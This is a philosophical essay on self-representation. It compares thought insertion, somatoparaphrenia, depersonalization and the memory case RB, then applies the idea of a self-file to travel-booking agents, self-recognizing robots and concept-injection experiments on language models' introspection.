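*The ownership of memories* (Fernández, 2023) proposes that people feel a memory is their own when they experience it as matching the past. In *The experience of ownership in memory*, Fernández calls RB the one relatively clear case of disowned memory. If Fernández is right, RB had lost a sense of how his memories related to past events, and his case would reveal much less about how people represent themselves. This account fits RB's comparison with imagining, but it fits less well with his statement that the events felt as if they had happened to someone else, because that statement is about whom they happened to.

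RB never doubted that the events were part of his life, and other people confirmed the ones that could be checked. He could still attribute the memories to himself, whatever feeling he had lost. In this respect he is more like a depersonalized patient than like Mellor's patient, although Klein compares him to someone with thought insertion.

### The disorders side by side

The table below compares RB and the three disorders across the components of a self-file. Marking items as one's own has three rows because the disorders affect ownership attribution, judgements of authorship and the feeling of mineness differently.

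| Component | Thought insertion | Somatoparaphrenia | Depersonalization | RB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels | Preserved: the patient can report the thought | Often impaired, but preserved in some patients who feel touch | Mostly preserved, though hunger and pain may be faint | Preserved: he recalls the scenes |
| Store | Preserved | Impaired for the limb | Preserved | Preserved |
| Link to action | Unknown | Unknown; weaker alarm at a needle | Preserved, but with less effect on emotion | Preserved: he can plan |
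| Reference of "I" | Preserved | Preserved | Preserved | Preserved |
| Ownership attribution | Impaired for some thoughts | Impaired for the limb | Preserved | Preserved, partly by inference |
| Judgement of authorship | Impaired for some thoughts | Unknown | Preserved | Unknown |
| Feeling of mineness | Unknown | Unknown | Impaired | Impaired for old memories |

Reference is the only component that no disorder impairs, but this is weaker evidence for separability than it seems. If "I" refers by rule to whoever is thinking, no patient could make it refer to anyone else, so the reports can only show that patients still use the word competently.

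We don't know whether patients with thought insertion or somatoparaphrenia lack the feeling of mineness, because philosophers disagree about what they mean by "not mine". We also don't know whether the link to action is intact, because hardly anyone has tested it. This is a serious gap, since guiding action is half of what defines a self-notion for Perry.

### From the disorders to the parts

The argument that self-representation has separable parts needs three premises:

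1. The disorders dissociate, so that each impairs something that another leaves intact.
2. If two functions dissociate, distinct mechanisms carry them out.
3. These distinct mechanisms are distinct parts of self-representation.

Many of the dissociations run in only one direction. In the reverse of thought insertion, a person would claim to produce thoughts that occurred only in someone else's mind, and none of the patients discussed so far reports this. Being the author of a thought may therefore depend on being its recipient.

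Klein and Nichols describe another example, DB, who after a cardiac arrest could not recall a single event from his life and was unaware that he had a past, but still knew his own personality traits. Such knowledge also survives Alzheimer's disease. Without a patient who remembers her life but has no idea what she is like, we can't rule out that knowledge of one's traits is just harder to destroy than memory of events.

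The clearest double dissociation concerns paralysed limbs. Some patients disown an arm that they know is paralysed, and others accept the arm as their own but deny that it is paralysed. This separates knowing whose an arm is from knowing what it can do, but it doesn't show that different parts of a self-file handle the two.

People can also judge that something is their own without feeling that it is, and vice versa. A depersonalized patient judges that a hand is hers without feeling that it is. The man with his son on his lap felt that the boy's arm was his own but could tell that the feeling was strange. He is a single case, though healthy people in the rubber hand experiment report something similar.

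A third pair of findings separates the sense of owning a hand from getting information from it. Moro, Zampini and Aglioti's two patients felt touch in a hand that they disowned. Garbarini's patients claimed an examiner's hand as their own, though no nerves connected it to their brains. A theory with a separate marking step needs both findings. However, Garbarini's patients also reported feeling pinpricks in the examiner's hand, so they show only that someone can claim a hand without receiving signals from it, not that she can claim it without seeming to feel anything there.

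A similar pair may exist for memory. Roache retells a story by the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who vividly remembered a bomb falling near his family's house during the Second World War. His brother Michael told him that the two of them had been away and that Sacks must have pictured the scene from another brother's letter. Sacks took a scene he had never witnessed to be his own memory, whereas RB recalled his own past without feeling that the memories were his. But Sacks had no relevant injury, and healthy people often forget where a mental picture came from, so his mistake tells us little about what brain damage can separate.

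### Whether the disorders come apart

FB disowned a hand and Mellor's patient disowned thoughts, which looks like another double dissociation. To confirm it, someone would have to test whether each patient recognized both their hands and their thoughts as their own. There is some reason to expect that people with schizophrenia would have trouble with both.

Klaver and Dijkerman (2016), in *Bodily Experience in Schizophrenia*, challenge the common view that schizophrenia disturbs the sense of agency but not the sense of body ownership. People with schizophrenia tend to experience the rubber hand illusion faster and more strongly than healthy people. Some of the studies relied on questionnaires, so the patients may only have been readier to agree with odd statements. But that wouldn't explain one experiment in which patients also judged their hidden hand to be closer to the rubber one than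 healthy people did, and only when both hands were stroked in synchrony.

In another experiment, people saw a live image of their hand projected a short distance from the real one. When the researchers delayed the image by half a second, most people stopped feeling that the hand they saw was theirs, but patients who currently felt that outside forces controlled them still felt that it was theirs. Nobody had replicated this result when Klaver and Dijkerman wrote.

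These patients accept too much as their own, whereas people with thought insertion accept too little. The experiments therefore count against a selective loss of agency in schizophrenia, but they don't show that the disturbance of body ownership also makes thoughts seem alien.

In *The paradoxical self*, Humpston (2018) goes further and treats schizophrenia as a single basic disturbance of self-awareness. She draws on the work of Louis Sass and Josef Parnas, who think the disturbance has two sides, each of which makes the other worse. The patient pays such close attention to her mental processes that they begin to seem like foreign objects, and she has a weaker sense of being present as the person having them. On this account, thought insertion is an end-product of the whole disturbance and shouldn't be treated as the loss of one removable part.

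Humpston cites interview studies in which unusual experiences of the self helped distinguish schizophrenia from other disorders. One study found no relationship between such experiences and borderline personality disorder, which often disturbs people's sense of identity. This suggests the interviews measure something more specific than general confusion about who one is.

But symptoms can occur together without sharing a mechanism, because one cause can disrupt several separate mechanisms. Humpston also notes that two people can both have a diagnosis of schizophrenia without sharing any symptoms. If they have the same basic disturbance, something else must determine which symptoms it causes in each of them, possibly a set of separate mechanisms. Her account also has little bearing on the comparison with somatoparaphrenia, because a stroke can cause somatoparaphrenia in someone who has never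 had schizophrenia.

A more basic doubt is whether patients' reports describe experiences at all. Duncan (2017), in *The Self Shows Up in Experience*, argues that people with thought insertion have lost the experience of being the author of their thoughts, and that other people must therefore have this experience. He acknowledges assuming that patients' reports reflect real disturbances in what they experience. If Langland-Hassan is right that thought insertion usually arises from suspicion, patients may not have lost any such experience.

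The doubt affects RB's case most, because that case rests almost entirely on his descriptions of how remembering felt. Others could confirm that he had been on the beach, but not that his memory of it didn't feel like his. The doubt affects the evidence from somatoparaphrenia less, because patients' weak response to an approaching needle doesn't depend on what they say, and the mirror experiment at least shows that their answers vary systematically with what they see.

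### One mechanism or several

Even a double dissociation doesn't always reveal two mechanisms. Suppose one house is always too cold and another is always too hot. We can't infer that houses have one device to prevent cold and another to prevent heat, because a single thermostat can be stuck too low or too high.

The mechanism that determines which hands a person accepts as her own could also fail in two directions. If its threshold for evidence were too high, she would reject her own hand even though she felt touch in it, and if it were too low, she would accept any real hand in a plausible position. Moro, Zampini and Aglioti's patients and Garbarini's patients would then have opposite faults in one mechanism. The damage in Garbarini's patients overlaps with the damage in somatoparaphrenia, which fits this suggestion. The two groups would still support a separate marking step, because receiving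 information from a hand would still differ from accepting it, but they wouldn't support separate mechanisms for claiming and disowning hands.

Somatoparaphrenia and thought insertion may also share a fault in how patients evaluate beliefs. A depersonalized patient and a patient with somatoparaphrenia can both look at a hand that doesn't feel like theirs, but only the patient with somatoparaphrenia accepts the idea that it belongs to someone else. This difference could come from a general ability to reject implausible ideas, rather than anything specific to the self. Someone with thought insertion could have the same fault, combined with a strange experience of a thought. In that case, ownership attribution would not be a separate component, and its row in the table would record how well each patient reasons.

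Langland-Hassan objects that a delusion sustained by a strange experience should disappear when the experience stops. In the mirror experiment, the delusion more or less disappeared in the two patients who saw the hand from a different angle. So a shared fault in evaluating beliefs remains a possible explanation of somatoparaphrenia, even if it is a poor explanation of Capgras.

To test whether thought insertion and somatoparaphrenia share a reasoning fault, researchers could give people with these delusions and people with depersonalization the same reasoning problems, on subjects unrelated to the self. If the patients with delusions all made the same kind of mistake and the depersonalized patients didn't, ownership attribution would look much less like a separate part of self-representation. Similar scores across the three groups would count against a shared fault.

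### Feeding a file and being part of it

The weakest of the three premises is that distinct mechanisms are distinct parts of self-representation, because a mechanism can supply information to the self-file without being part of it. The nerves from the stomach, for example, help a person to know that she is hungry. If they stop working, her self-file lacks something it would normally contain, even though the nerves are not part of the file.

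Van Leeuwen counts a file's connections to the channels that supply it with information as part of what makes it a self-notion. Similarly, something is a letterbox partly because people deliver letters to it, though those people aren't part of the letterbox. His version of the theory therefore makes it easy to overlook that the channels need not be inside the file, even if the connections to them are essential.

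Whether a channel counts as a component depends partly on how "component" is defined. The table uses the term broadly, so that damage to a channel leaves a partial self-file, and on this usage the argument for separable parts succeeds easily. But it then establishes little more than the uncontroversial point that people learn about themselves in several ways and can lose one without losing the others, as when a blind person still feels hungry.

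The argument is more interesting if a part must be specific to self-representation. The ability to reject implausible ideas wouldn't qualify, since people use it on every subject. The emotional colouring that may be missing in depersonalization wouldn't either, because losing it seems to make the street feel unreal as well as the patient's hand. A mechanism that determines which limbs are one's own would probably qualify, and so would one that identifies the author of a thought, unless it is just ordinary reasoning about causes. The "I" that Klein and Nichols think is missing from RB's memories would qualify if it exists, but RB experiences new memories as his own, so it's doubtful that a general mechanism for adding the "I" had broken.

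### Four readings of the table

The reading closest to Perry's posits a single file with several channels and a separate judgement about who produced a thought. It explains why patients in every column still use "I" competently, and why Mellor's patient can place a thought in her own mind while denying that she produced it. But a judgement about authorship can't explain why a patient disowns a hand, because people don't produce their hands as they produce thoughts. A defender would have to add a judgement about limbs, and perhaps one about memories to account for RB, and each addition would leave less for the single file to explain. The strongest evidence against this reading would be a patient who was aware of a thought by introspection and sincerely denied even that it was occurring in her mind.

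Another possibility is that people have several files on themselves, which are usually linked so closely that they work as one. A disowned hand would have its own file, with a broken link to the others. This is probably the best explanation of the patients who accepted a hand in the mirror and rejected it a few seconds later, since people can fail to notice a contradiction between separate files. RB might have had one file on the man before the accident and another on the man after it. But he knew that they were the same man and used facts about the earlier one freely, so information would have been passing between the files, perhaps well enough that there would be no reason to count two.

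An experiment could show whether the hand in the mirror has a separate file. Researchers could put a spot of ink on the patient's left hand where she could see it only in the mirror, then ask her, while she looked directly at the hand, whether her own left hand had ink on it. If she said no because she took the hand in front of her to be someone else's and had no other hand in mind, the link between what she saw in the mirror and her self-file would be broken. If she said yes and looked for her own hand elsewhere, the information would have stayed in her self-file, and only her recognition of the hand would have failed.

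Someone could also read the table as evidence that there is no self-file, and that there might only be separate processes for attributing limbs, thoughts and memories. This would explain why a disorder can affect a single arm or a few thoughts about bananas and nothing else, but not how people combine the results of these processes. Mellor's patient complains that the thoughts are in *her* mind, and RB used what he knew about his past to make sense of his present. For Perry, a collection of information that someone can combine and act on is already a self-notion, so denying that there is a file means denying that people can combine the information in this way. The reading would gain support from people who could say "my arm hurts" and "my name is on the list" but could combine the two facts only by working out that both were about the same person.

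On the remaining reading, the file depends on a more basic self-awareness. A person must already be aware of her experiences as her own before she can collect information about herself. Henriksen and colleagues, Humpston and Billon all defend something like this, though they disagree about whether the basic awareness can be lost. The reading fits the general changes that many people with schizophrenia notice before they have delusions. It also lets us take seriously the complaints of depersonalized patients who still know who they are.

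It explains less well why the columns of the table differ. Klein thinks that RB kept a first-person perspective on his memories and lost only the feeling of owning them. If so, his basic self-awareness was intact, and something else has to explain the loss of that feeling. If his basic self-awareness was damaged, it is hard to see why the damage spared his memories of everything since the accident.

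Evidence against this reading would be a person who had lost basic self-awareness but whose self-file still collected information and guided her actions normally. Severely depersonalized patients come closest. A defender could reply that anyone who says "I" must have kept some basic self-awareness, but then no patient who can talk could count against the reading. A defender would do better to predict that people who report more disturbed self-awareness in interviews will also be worse at combining information about themselves or acting on it. A clear negative result would suggest that the file doesn't depend on whatever the interviews measure.

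### What "normally" protects

The word "normally" doesn't make Perry's theory untestable, as long as he uses it only to allow for crossed nerves. Hunger is a self-informative channel only if people's hunger usually reflects the state of their own stomachs. One mad scientist in a cinema wouldn't make the claim about hunger false, but it would be false if half of all people had crossed nerves.

A defender can extend the theory to the disorders by saying that information from the inside *normally* enters the file as the person's own and *normally* leads her to act on it. With these qualifications, no disorder could refute the theory, because every patient would count as an exception.

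The theory still has content, since a cardiac arrest isn't evidence against the claim that hearts normally pump blood. But a cardiologist can also identify which part of the heart has failed and predict what else should go wrong as a result. A self-file theory that only classifies patients as abnormal can't identify which part of self-representation has failed or predict what other problems should follow.

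Van Leeuwen's list of what constitutes a self-notion has the same weakness. He says each link to an action is only "part of" what makes the file a self-notion. He needs this qualification because a woman who is too paralysed to lift a cup or scratch can still think about herself. But he doesn't specify how many links a file could lose and still be a self-notion. Without an answer, nobody can tell a partial self-file from a file of another kind.

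Van Leeuwen's own example suggests a stricter version. He imagines that Jean Valjean, the hero of *Les Misérables*, has two files on himself without knowing it, one on prisoner 24601 and one called V. When Valjean sees that he is facing a fence or feels a toothache, that information goes into V. When he wants V to have a drink, his arm lifts a cup to his own lips. V, not the file on 24601, is therefore his self-notion.

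The example implies that the file that takes in what Valjean feels also guides what he does for himself. Watching whether a patient shields a disowned hand would therefore test the theory directly. If she reliably protected the hand as quickly as her own right hand while sincerely insisting that it was her niece's, the file behind her explicit judgements would not be the one guiding her actions. That would be evidence against a single file with both roles. Recanati could explain the result with his distinction between the proto-file and the SELF file.

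A strict version should also predict that two items in the same self-file combine without any intermediate thought such as "that person is me". RB would have been ideal to test, because for several months he had both owned and unowned memories. He said he could infer that an unowned memory was about him, and that this "doesn't take much". Researchers could have timed his answers to questions that required him to combine a memory with something about his present life. If he had been consistently slower with unowned memories than with owned ones that were equally old and vivid, the unowned memories would not have been fully in his self-file. If there had been no difference, the feeling of ownership would have been separate from the file, and losing it would have left the file intact.

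## What a partial or fragmented self-file would be in an artificial system

An incomplete self-file should be easier to study in an artificial system than in a patient, provided that a system can have one without hunger, nerves or hands. An engineer can read what the system has stored, cut one connection and see what changes. Nobody could look inside RB's mind to see whether his memories of the beach were in the same file as his plans for the future.

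### No file, part of a file or several files

Some robot vacuum cleaners return to their dock when the battery runs low. Such a machine has a channel that carries information about its own battery, and an action that recharges it. If the information only triggers the action, the machine has no self-file, because it doesn't keep the information or combine it with anything else. If it also stored the fact that its wheels slip on the rug, and set off earlier because its battery was low and the rug lay on the way back, it would have a very simple self-file.

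A system can also store a great deal about itself without having a self-file. Perry imagines that a university library posts a list of its worst borrowers by card number. He is amazed at how often the holder of card 1234567 returns books late, and doesn't realize that he is the holder. A database might list every computer in a building, including the one it runs on, but that computer's entry is not a self-file if it makes no difference to what the computer does for itself.

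A partial self-file has some of the normal components but lacks others. A system with a fragmented self-file has several files about itself, and items in different files don't combine as they would in a single file. The table gives a condition for each component and a way to check it.

| Component | What an artificial system needs | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Channels | A source of information that normally concerns only that system | See whether its readings follow changes in the system and ignore changes in similar systems |
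| Store | A place where items from different channels stay and combine, without an extra premise that they concern the same thing | Supply two items separately and see whether the system acts on both together |
| Link to action | Stored items that affect what the system does to or for itself | Change an item and see whether the system's behaviour changes to suit |
| Reference | Channels and actions that belong to one and the same system | Trace which system the information comes from and which system the actions affect |
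| Marking | A difference in how the system treats its own states and products and those of others | Swap the attribution and see whether the system treats the item differently |

The condition for reference is harder to apply to language models than to people. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. An agent here is a language model with access to tools such as email or a booking system. The same model can run in thousands of agents at once, so "I" in its output might refer to the model, one run of it, or the agent with all its files and tools. The agent fits the conditions best, because its files and tools supply the information and carry out the actions.

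Marking also matters more for such an agent than for Elwood in his hospital bed. Elwood's feelings of hunger normally concern only his own stomach, so they don't need to be labelled as being about him, just as the numbers in Ismael's Tucson directory don't need an area code. But an agent built on a language model receives its users' instructions, its tools' replies and its own earlier output as text in a single sequence. That text concerns many people and things, so something has to show which items are about the agent.

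### An agent that books travel

A company might use an agent to book trips for its staff. The agent writes notes for later use, and a separate record lists every action it takes. Its tools send it messages, including confirmations from airlines and warnings about its budget. The record and the budget warnings normally concern only this agent, so they are self-informative channels, unlike an airline's timetable.

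Suppose the notes give a spending limit of £500 per trip, and the record shows that the agent has already paid £350 for a flight. When someone asks it to book a £220 hotel room, the agent requests approval first. It has combined two items about itself and adjusted its own spending.

If a fault cuts the agent off from the record, it can find out whether it has bought the flight only by asking the airline, as it would for anyone else's booking. If it doesn't ask, it may buy a second ticket. Its notes and messages still work together, so it has a partial self-file with a missing channel, like a person who can't feel her arm and has to look to see where it is.

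The agent's own output could also be stored as somebody else's. While planning a trip, the agent guesses that the client would like the Grand Hotel. A program that condenses old conversations saves this as "The client wants the Grand Hotel". A week later, the agent turns down a cheaper hotel because it treats its own guess as an instruction.

This could easily happen. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, point out that most agents store their memories as plain text, which makes it hard to tell observations from inferences. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, found that language models often attributed their own words to the user after a delay.

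The mistake is not very similar to thought insertion, though. Mellor's patient knows that the thoughts she attributes to Andrews occur in her mind, whereas nothing in the agent's files connects the guess with the agent. A closer parallel would be an agent whose record showed that a sentence had appeared in its output, but whose notes listed the client as the author. That agent would distinguish between having a sentence in its output and having written it, but would be wrong about who wrote it.

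Two stores can also stay unlinked when every item in them is correct. Suppose an agent's notes use "I", but the booking system lists it as account 0417. The agent receives a message that account 0417 will lose access at five, and its notes contain a plan to wait until six to book a flight. If the agent doesn't connect the two, it can answer questions about the account and about its plans, but it will still wait until six to book. It is in the same position as Perry with his library card.

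Jin and colleagues describe a similar problem with information about other people. If someone asks how many screenplays Joanna has written, a system may find mentions of her first screenplay, a later project and a recent work, and count them as three screenplays when they are stages of one.

A more serious split would occur if each store had its own channel and its own actions. Suppose one part of the agent monitors spending and blocks payments when the budget runs out, but adds nothing to the notes. The agent's next payment fails, and it reports that the hotel has refused its card. The monitor has acted on correct information about the agent, but the file used for the agent's explanations wrongly records the hotel as the cause. Recanati's distinction between a proto-file that guides action and a SELF file for explicit thought would describe this agent better than Perry's single file. But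 this counts as fragmentation only if the monitor is part of the agent, because if it belongs to the bank, the agent just lacks information that the bank has.

### When a wrong label is only a bug

Software often attaches the wrong name to something. Most of these errors have nothing to do with self-representation, which depends on whether the stored item guides action as information about the agent itself.

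Suppose the agent has emailed a client the wrong price. If its record attributes the email to the agent, the agent should send a correction. If the record attributes the email to the hotel, the agent may complain to the hotel. The label affects whether the agent corrects its own mistake, so a wrong label is a fault in its self-file. But if only an accountant uses the label, to prepare a monthly bill, a wrong label is an ordinary bug because it doesn't affect what the agent does.

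The agent might also say that the hotel sent the email but still send the correction, because it uses a different store to handle outgoing mail. It would resemble a patient who insisted that a hand was her niece's but shielded it from a needle as quickly as she shielded her other hand.

Better records would prevent some of these faults. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, recommends that each item in an agent's memory include its source, the time and the agent that wrote it. Jin and colleagues built a memory in which a statement counts as a fact only if it links to the original words that support it. On a test with 400 questions about long conversations, their system averaged 48.3, compared with 40.7 for the next best. But an agent could keep perfect track of who told it what about Joanna without using any information about itself.

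### Robots that pick out their own bodies

Robots are closer to Perry's examples, because a robot can measure its joint angles much as a person feels the position of her limbs. *DIJE* (2025), a paper on how robots recognize their own bodies, describes two kinds of method. One relies on prior knowledge of the robot's structure, and the other matches movements in the camera image to the movements of the robot's joints. A robot may not need either to pass a test of self-recognition. *Robot in the mirror* (2020) mentions a Nao, a small humanoid robot, that engineers designed to pass a mirror test by logical reasoning.

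Perry, borrowing from Wittgenstein, suggests that someone who isn't sure which person in a room he is can raise his arm and see whose arm goes up. Lanillos, Pages and Cheng (2020), in *Robot self/other distinction*, had the robot TIAGo do something similar. It waved its arm at irregular intervals, learned how its movements changed the camera image, and calculated how likely it was to have caused what the camera showed. It recognized itself in all 100 trials in front of a mirror. It also correctly classified both a similar robot and a person trying to copy its movements as something other than itself.

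If another robot had moved in perfect synchrony with TIAGo, TIAGo would have classified it as itself. Garbarini's patients made the same kind of error when they claimed an examiner's hand as their own. TIAGo had a self-informative channel and a way to mark movements as its own, but the marking had little effect on what it did next. Lanillos and colleagues note that it couldn't have passed Gallup's original mirror test, because it hadn't learned to connect a touch on its body with the reflection and respond to it. They don't claim that it was conscious of itself.

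In more recent work, a robot's ability to pick out its own body does affect what it can do. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, filmed a humanoid robot while a person moved nearby. They gave a neural network the robot's joint angles and the outlines of both bodies, without labeling which outline was the robot's. The network learned from the fact that the joint angles at any moment should match one outline in that moment's frame, but usually neither outline in a frame from another time.

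The network picked the right body in 99.7% of the test frames. It was also right 99.5% of the time in a simulation with two identical robots, where appearance couldn't help. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which received the same kind of information but no training on the task, were right between 43% and 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The robot learned a three-dimensional model of its body from the outlines the network had picked. With models of this kind, it got its hand close enough to a small lamp to switch it on in 44 of 50 attempts. It also reached the lamp through a hole in a board in 10 of 14 tests.

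Chen and colleagues then swapped the robot's outline for the other body's in some of the training frames. They measured how well the predicted body overlapped with the real one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was 0.90 with no swaps, 0.87 with 10% of the frames swapped, 0.52 with 40% and 0.11 with 50%. Even a few swaps made the model include faint patches around the other body.

This is a controlled experiment on what happens when a system marks the wrong things as its own. It shows that the marking affects what the robot learns about itself. But the researchers measured the effect on the robot's model of its body, not on its reaching, so we can only infer how the robot would have acted with a damaged model.

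The robot also couldn't have made the mistake that defines somatoparaphrenia. The network always had to choose between the robot's body and another one, so it could pick the wrong body but couldn't reject both. Another limitation is that the camera stood about two metres in front of the robot and showed its body as an onlooker would see it. Fotopoulou's two patients had much less trouble recognizing their hands in a mirror, which gives a similar view, than when they looked down at them.

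### Rubber hands for robots

Other researchers have tried to give robots the rubber hand illusion. Hinz, Lanillos and colleagues (2018), in *Drifting perceptual patterns suggest prediction errors fusion rather than hypothesis selection*, compared a robot arm with 20 people. After the usual stroking of the real and rubber hands, each person indicated where their own hidden index finger was. When the hands were 15 to 25 centimetres apart, people's estimates moved 13 to 15 millimetres towards the rubber hand on average, and less at greater distances.

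The robot estimated the position of its arm from its joint angles, a camera and touch sensors, and its estimates drifted in a similar way. However, the researchers had adjusted some of the program's settings to fit the human data, which weakens the evidence that robots and people make the error for the same reason.

In *Brain-inspired bodily self-perception model for robot rubber hand illusion*, Zhao, Lu and Zeng (2023) first had a humanoid robot, iCub, learn by watching its hand move. They then hid the hand behind a tablet that showed a rotated image of it. When they rotated the image by 12 degrees, the robot's estimate of the hand's direction was wrong by the full 12 degrees. At 30 degrees the error was 24 degrees, and at 45 degrees the image had no effect. In a simulation, the illusion also disappeared when the image lagged half a second behind the hand or showed a completely different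 hand.

Zhao and colleagues also disconnected parts of the simulated network, which had two stages for combining vision with felt position. The illusion never occurred when the earlier stage was missing, and the robot relied mainly on vision at most angles when the later one was. In patients, opposite faults like these could come from a single mechanism with its threshold too high or too low. The researchers knew that the robot's faults came from damage to two different parts because they had built the network. But the network only estimates the direction of a hand and doesn't store the result in a file with other information about the robot, so it is a better model of damage to the channels than of a partial self-file.

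In these experiments, the robot estimates where its hand is but doesn't have to work out whether it moved the hand it sees. *An interdisciplinary overview of developmental indices and behavioral measures* (2019) suggests testing robots with an "active" version of the illusion, which could separate agency from ownership. It would be especially informative to find one robot that accepted a hand as its own but not the hand's movements, and another that accepted the movements as its own but not the hand.

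### Whether a label can mean "I"

In one of Zhao and colleagues' simulated tests, the robot moved a hand that it couldn't see, and neurons in the last stage of its network fired. The researchers describe this as the robot thinking the hand was its own. A critic could object that a firing neuron, or a "self" tag, is just a label and not a first-person representation.

Perry would agree that the label isn't enough, but he also denies that thoughts about oneself need an inner word for "I". A newborn who sees a nipple and starts to suck has primitive self-knowledge without any such word. Using a name instead of "I" doesn't show that someone lacks a self-notion either. Perry imagines President de Gaulle at dinner asking someone to pass the salt to President de Gaulle. De Gaulle still knows that he is the one who wants the salt. An agent could likewise store everything about itself under "account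 0417" and still have a self-file, if those entries guided what it did for itself.

Labels showing who said what can affect how language models behave. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, studied conversations in which one model played a client with a particular personality and another responded. Models in these conversations sometimes "echo", slipping out of their role and talking like their partner. Luo and Laban stored each conversation under the speakers' names, then showed it to each model with its own lines marked as its own and the rest as its partner's. When GPT-4o-mini played both parts, human raters found echoing in 82% of a sample of ordinary conversations, but in none of those with the new labels.

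However, *Echoing* (2025) reports that the problem became less common but didn't disappear when agents declared their role at every turn. The labels in Luo and Laban's study also don't meet the conditions for a self-file. A separate program supplied them to mark the lines of a character, such as an 18-year-old student, and keep the model in that role. They contained no information about the model's own errors or limits and didn't help it address them.

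The critic is therefore right about these labels and about the neurons in the simulated robot's network. But the objection is less convincing against the travel agent's record of its emails. That record tracks what the agent has done and leads it to correct its own mistakes, which is all Perry requires.

### Whether a self-file needs experience

Billon's account suggests a different objection. If self-awareness requires acquaintance with oneself in experience, a machine could meet every condition in the table without being self-aware. A self-file theorist can accept this, because the conditions describe how a system handles information and leave open whether handling it this way amounts to self-awareness. Perry and Billon would disagree about that.

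The rubber hand studies give Billon some support. In the study by Hinz and colleagues, participants whose estimates moved further did not report a significantly stronger illusion. On average, participants slightly disagreed with the statement that they felt as if the rubber hand were theirs. The researchers acknowledge that their model might explain the drift without explaining the illusion of ownership. So a robot whose estimates drift like a person's may have nothing like the feeling that a hand is its own.

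This also limits how far the three disorders can have counterparts in machines. An agent can attribute its own words or actions to someone else, as patients do in thought insertion and somatoparaphrenia. But a depersonalized patient usually makes the right attributions and complains about how things feel. A machine could at most reproduce the effects of such feelings. For example, an agent might correctly record that it sent an email but keep checking with the mail server before relying on the record. It would resemble the patient who went into a shop to get proof of being himself, but its behaviour wouldn't show that anything felt strange to it.

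### What is normal for a machine

Human disorders are departures from normal function, and Perry can appeal to evolution to explain what is normal for animals. An animal's hunger, for example, carries information about its own body and leads to behaviour that helps it survive. A travel-booking agent has no evolutionary history. If it keeps no record of its own actions, it isn't obvious whether this is more like a woman losing feeling in her arm, which is a loss of normal function, or being unable to sense magnetic fields, which is normal for humans.

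One answer is that designers decide what is normal, though this works only for parts that somebody designed for a purpose. Ismael notes that engineers, like nature, assign certain processes the job of carrying information. If a developer added the record so that the agent could keep track of its actions, and the agent can't read it, then something isn't doing its job. But much of a language model's behaviour comes from training, and its developers may not have intended it. One company may also train the model, another connect it to tools, and a third use it for something neither had planned.

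The agent's own past is another standard. If last week it could combine its notes with its record, but after an update it can't, it has lost an ability, whatever anyone intended. This standard doesn't help with an agent that never had a record.

Counting entries may be enough to decide whether a channel is self-informative. A record is self-informative if nearly all its entries concern the agent that reads them. If two agents share one record equally, half of what each reads will be about the other, as if half of all people had nerves that carried signals from someone else's body.

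Counting channels can't show that one is missing, because that depends on which channels the agent ought to have. Calling a self-file "partial" therefore means comparing it with that of the same agent before an update, or of a version that has the missing channel. An engineer can make that comparison without deciding whether the agent has a disorder. To call its mistakes delusions, she would also need a standard for how the agent ought to reason, and for many agents nobody has set one.

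## Experiments on how language models attribute thoughts and text to themselves

Mellor's patient wrongly believed that Eamonn Andrews put thoughts into her mind. Researchers can put something like a thought into a language model, and because they know what they put in and when, they can check whether the model describes it correctly. This mainly tests whether the model has a channel that carries information about its own activity. Researchers can also write words into the model's side of a conversation and ask whether it meant to say them, which tests whether it can mark what it produces as its own.

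### How to inject a concept

A language model splits text into words and word fragments, called tokens, and passes them through dozens of layers of processing. Its activity at each layer is a long list of numbers. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, changed these numbers in several versions of Claude, the language model made by his employer, Anthropic. To inject the concept of bread, for example, he would:

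1. Ask the model to talk about bread and record its activity at one layer just before it answers.
2. Subtract the model's average activity when asked about other words. What remains is a pattern that stands for bread.
3. Start a new conversation, tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half the trials, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
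4. Add the pattern to the model's activity at the same layer, from just before the question until the end of the answer.

The injection changes the model's activity from *h* to *h* + α*v*, where *v* is the pattern and α is the strength of the injection. When α is too small, the model usually reports nothing. When α is too large, the concept dominates the model's answer. After a strong injection of "vegetables", one answer was that fruits and vegetables "are good for me".

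Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model answered coherently, said it detected a thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best strength and layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. Opus 4 did about as well, and the other models did worse. Opus 4.1 was the newest model he tested, and several successors have been released since, so the figure may be out of date.

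Although 20% is low, none of the Claude models in public use claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. To check whether the injections simply made the model say yes more often, Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no. Opus 4.1 did not say yes more often than usual. Some versions that Anthropic had trained to refuse fewer requests, however, raised many false alarms. Models trained only to predict text, not to act as assistants, all raised false alarms at least as often as they named the right concept.

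### Noticing the concept before mentioning it

If an injection makes a model start writing about loaves and ovens, the model could infer from its own answer that someone had injected "bread", since nothing in the conversation led up to it. Anyone with a transcript could infer the same, so this way of finding out would not be self-informative. In one trial, the model denied detecting anything, described its "typical amphitheaters", remarked that this was odd, and only then reported an injected thought. Lindsey did not count such answers as successes. When the model reports a thought before the concept has affected its words, it can't have learned about the thought from those words.

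The successes are therefore evidence of a channel from the model's internal states to its self-reports, and the failures mostly show that this channel is unreliable. In one more suggestive failure, after an injection of "ocean", the model said that it detected no injected thought but added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". The concept affected what the model wrote but not what it reported about itself. The injection may just have been strong enough to influence a few words but too weak for the model to report, although the same pattern in a patient might suggest separate mechanisms.

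A model that succeeds is also right about where the thought came from, but it has already been told in the prompt that a researcher may be injecting thoughts. Walsh's volunteers were also told about the engineer before they rated their thoughts. In another test, Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual. Injections raised the rate of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested any awareness of the concept.

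### Knowing that something is there but not what it is

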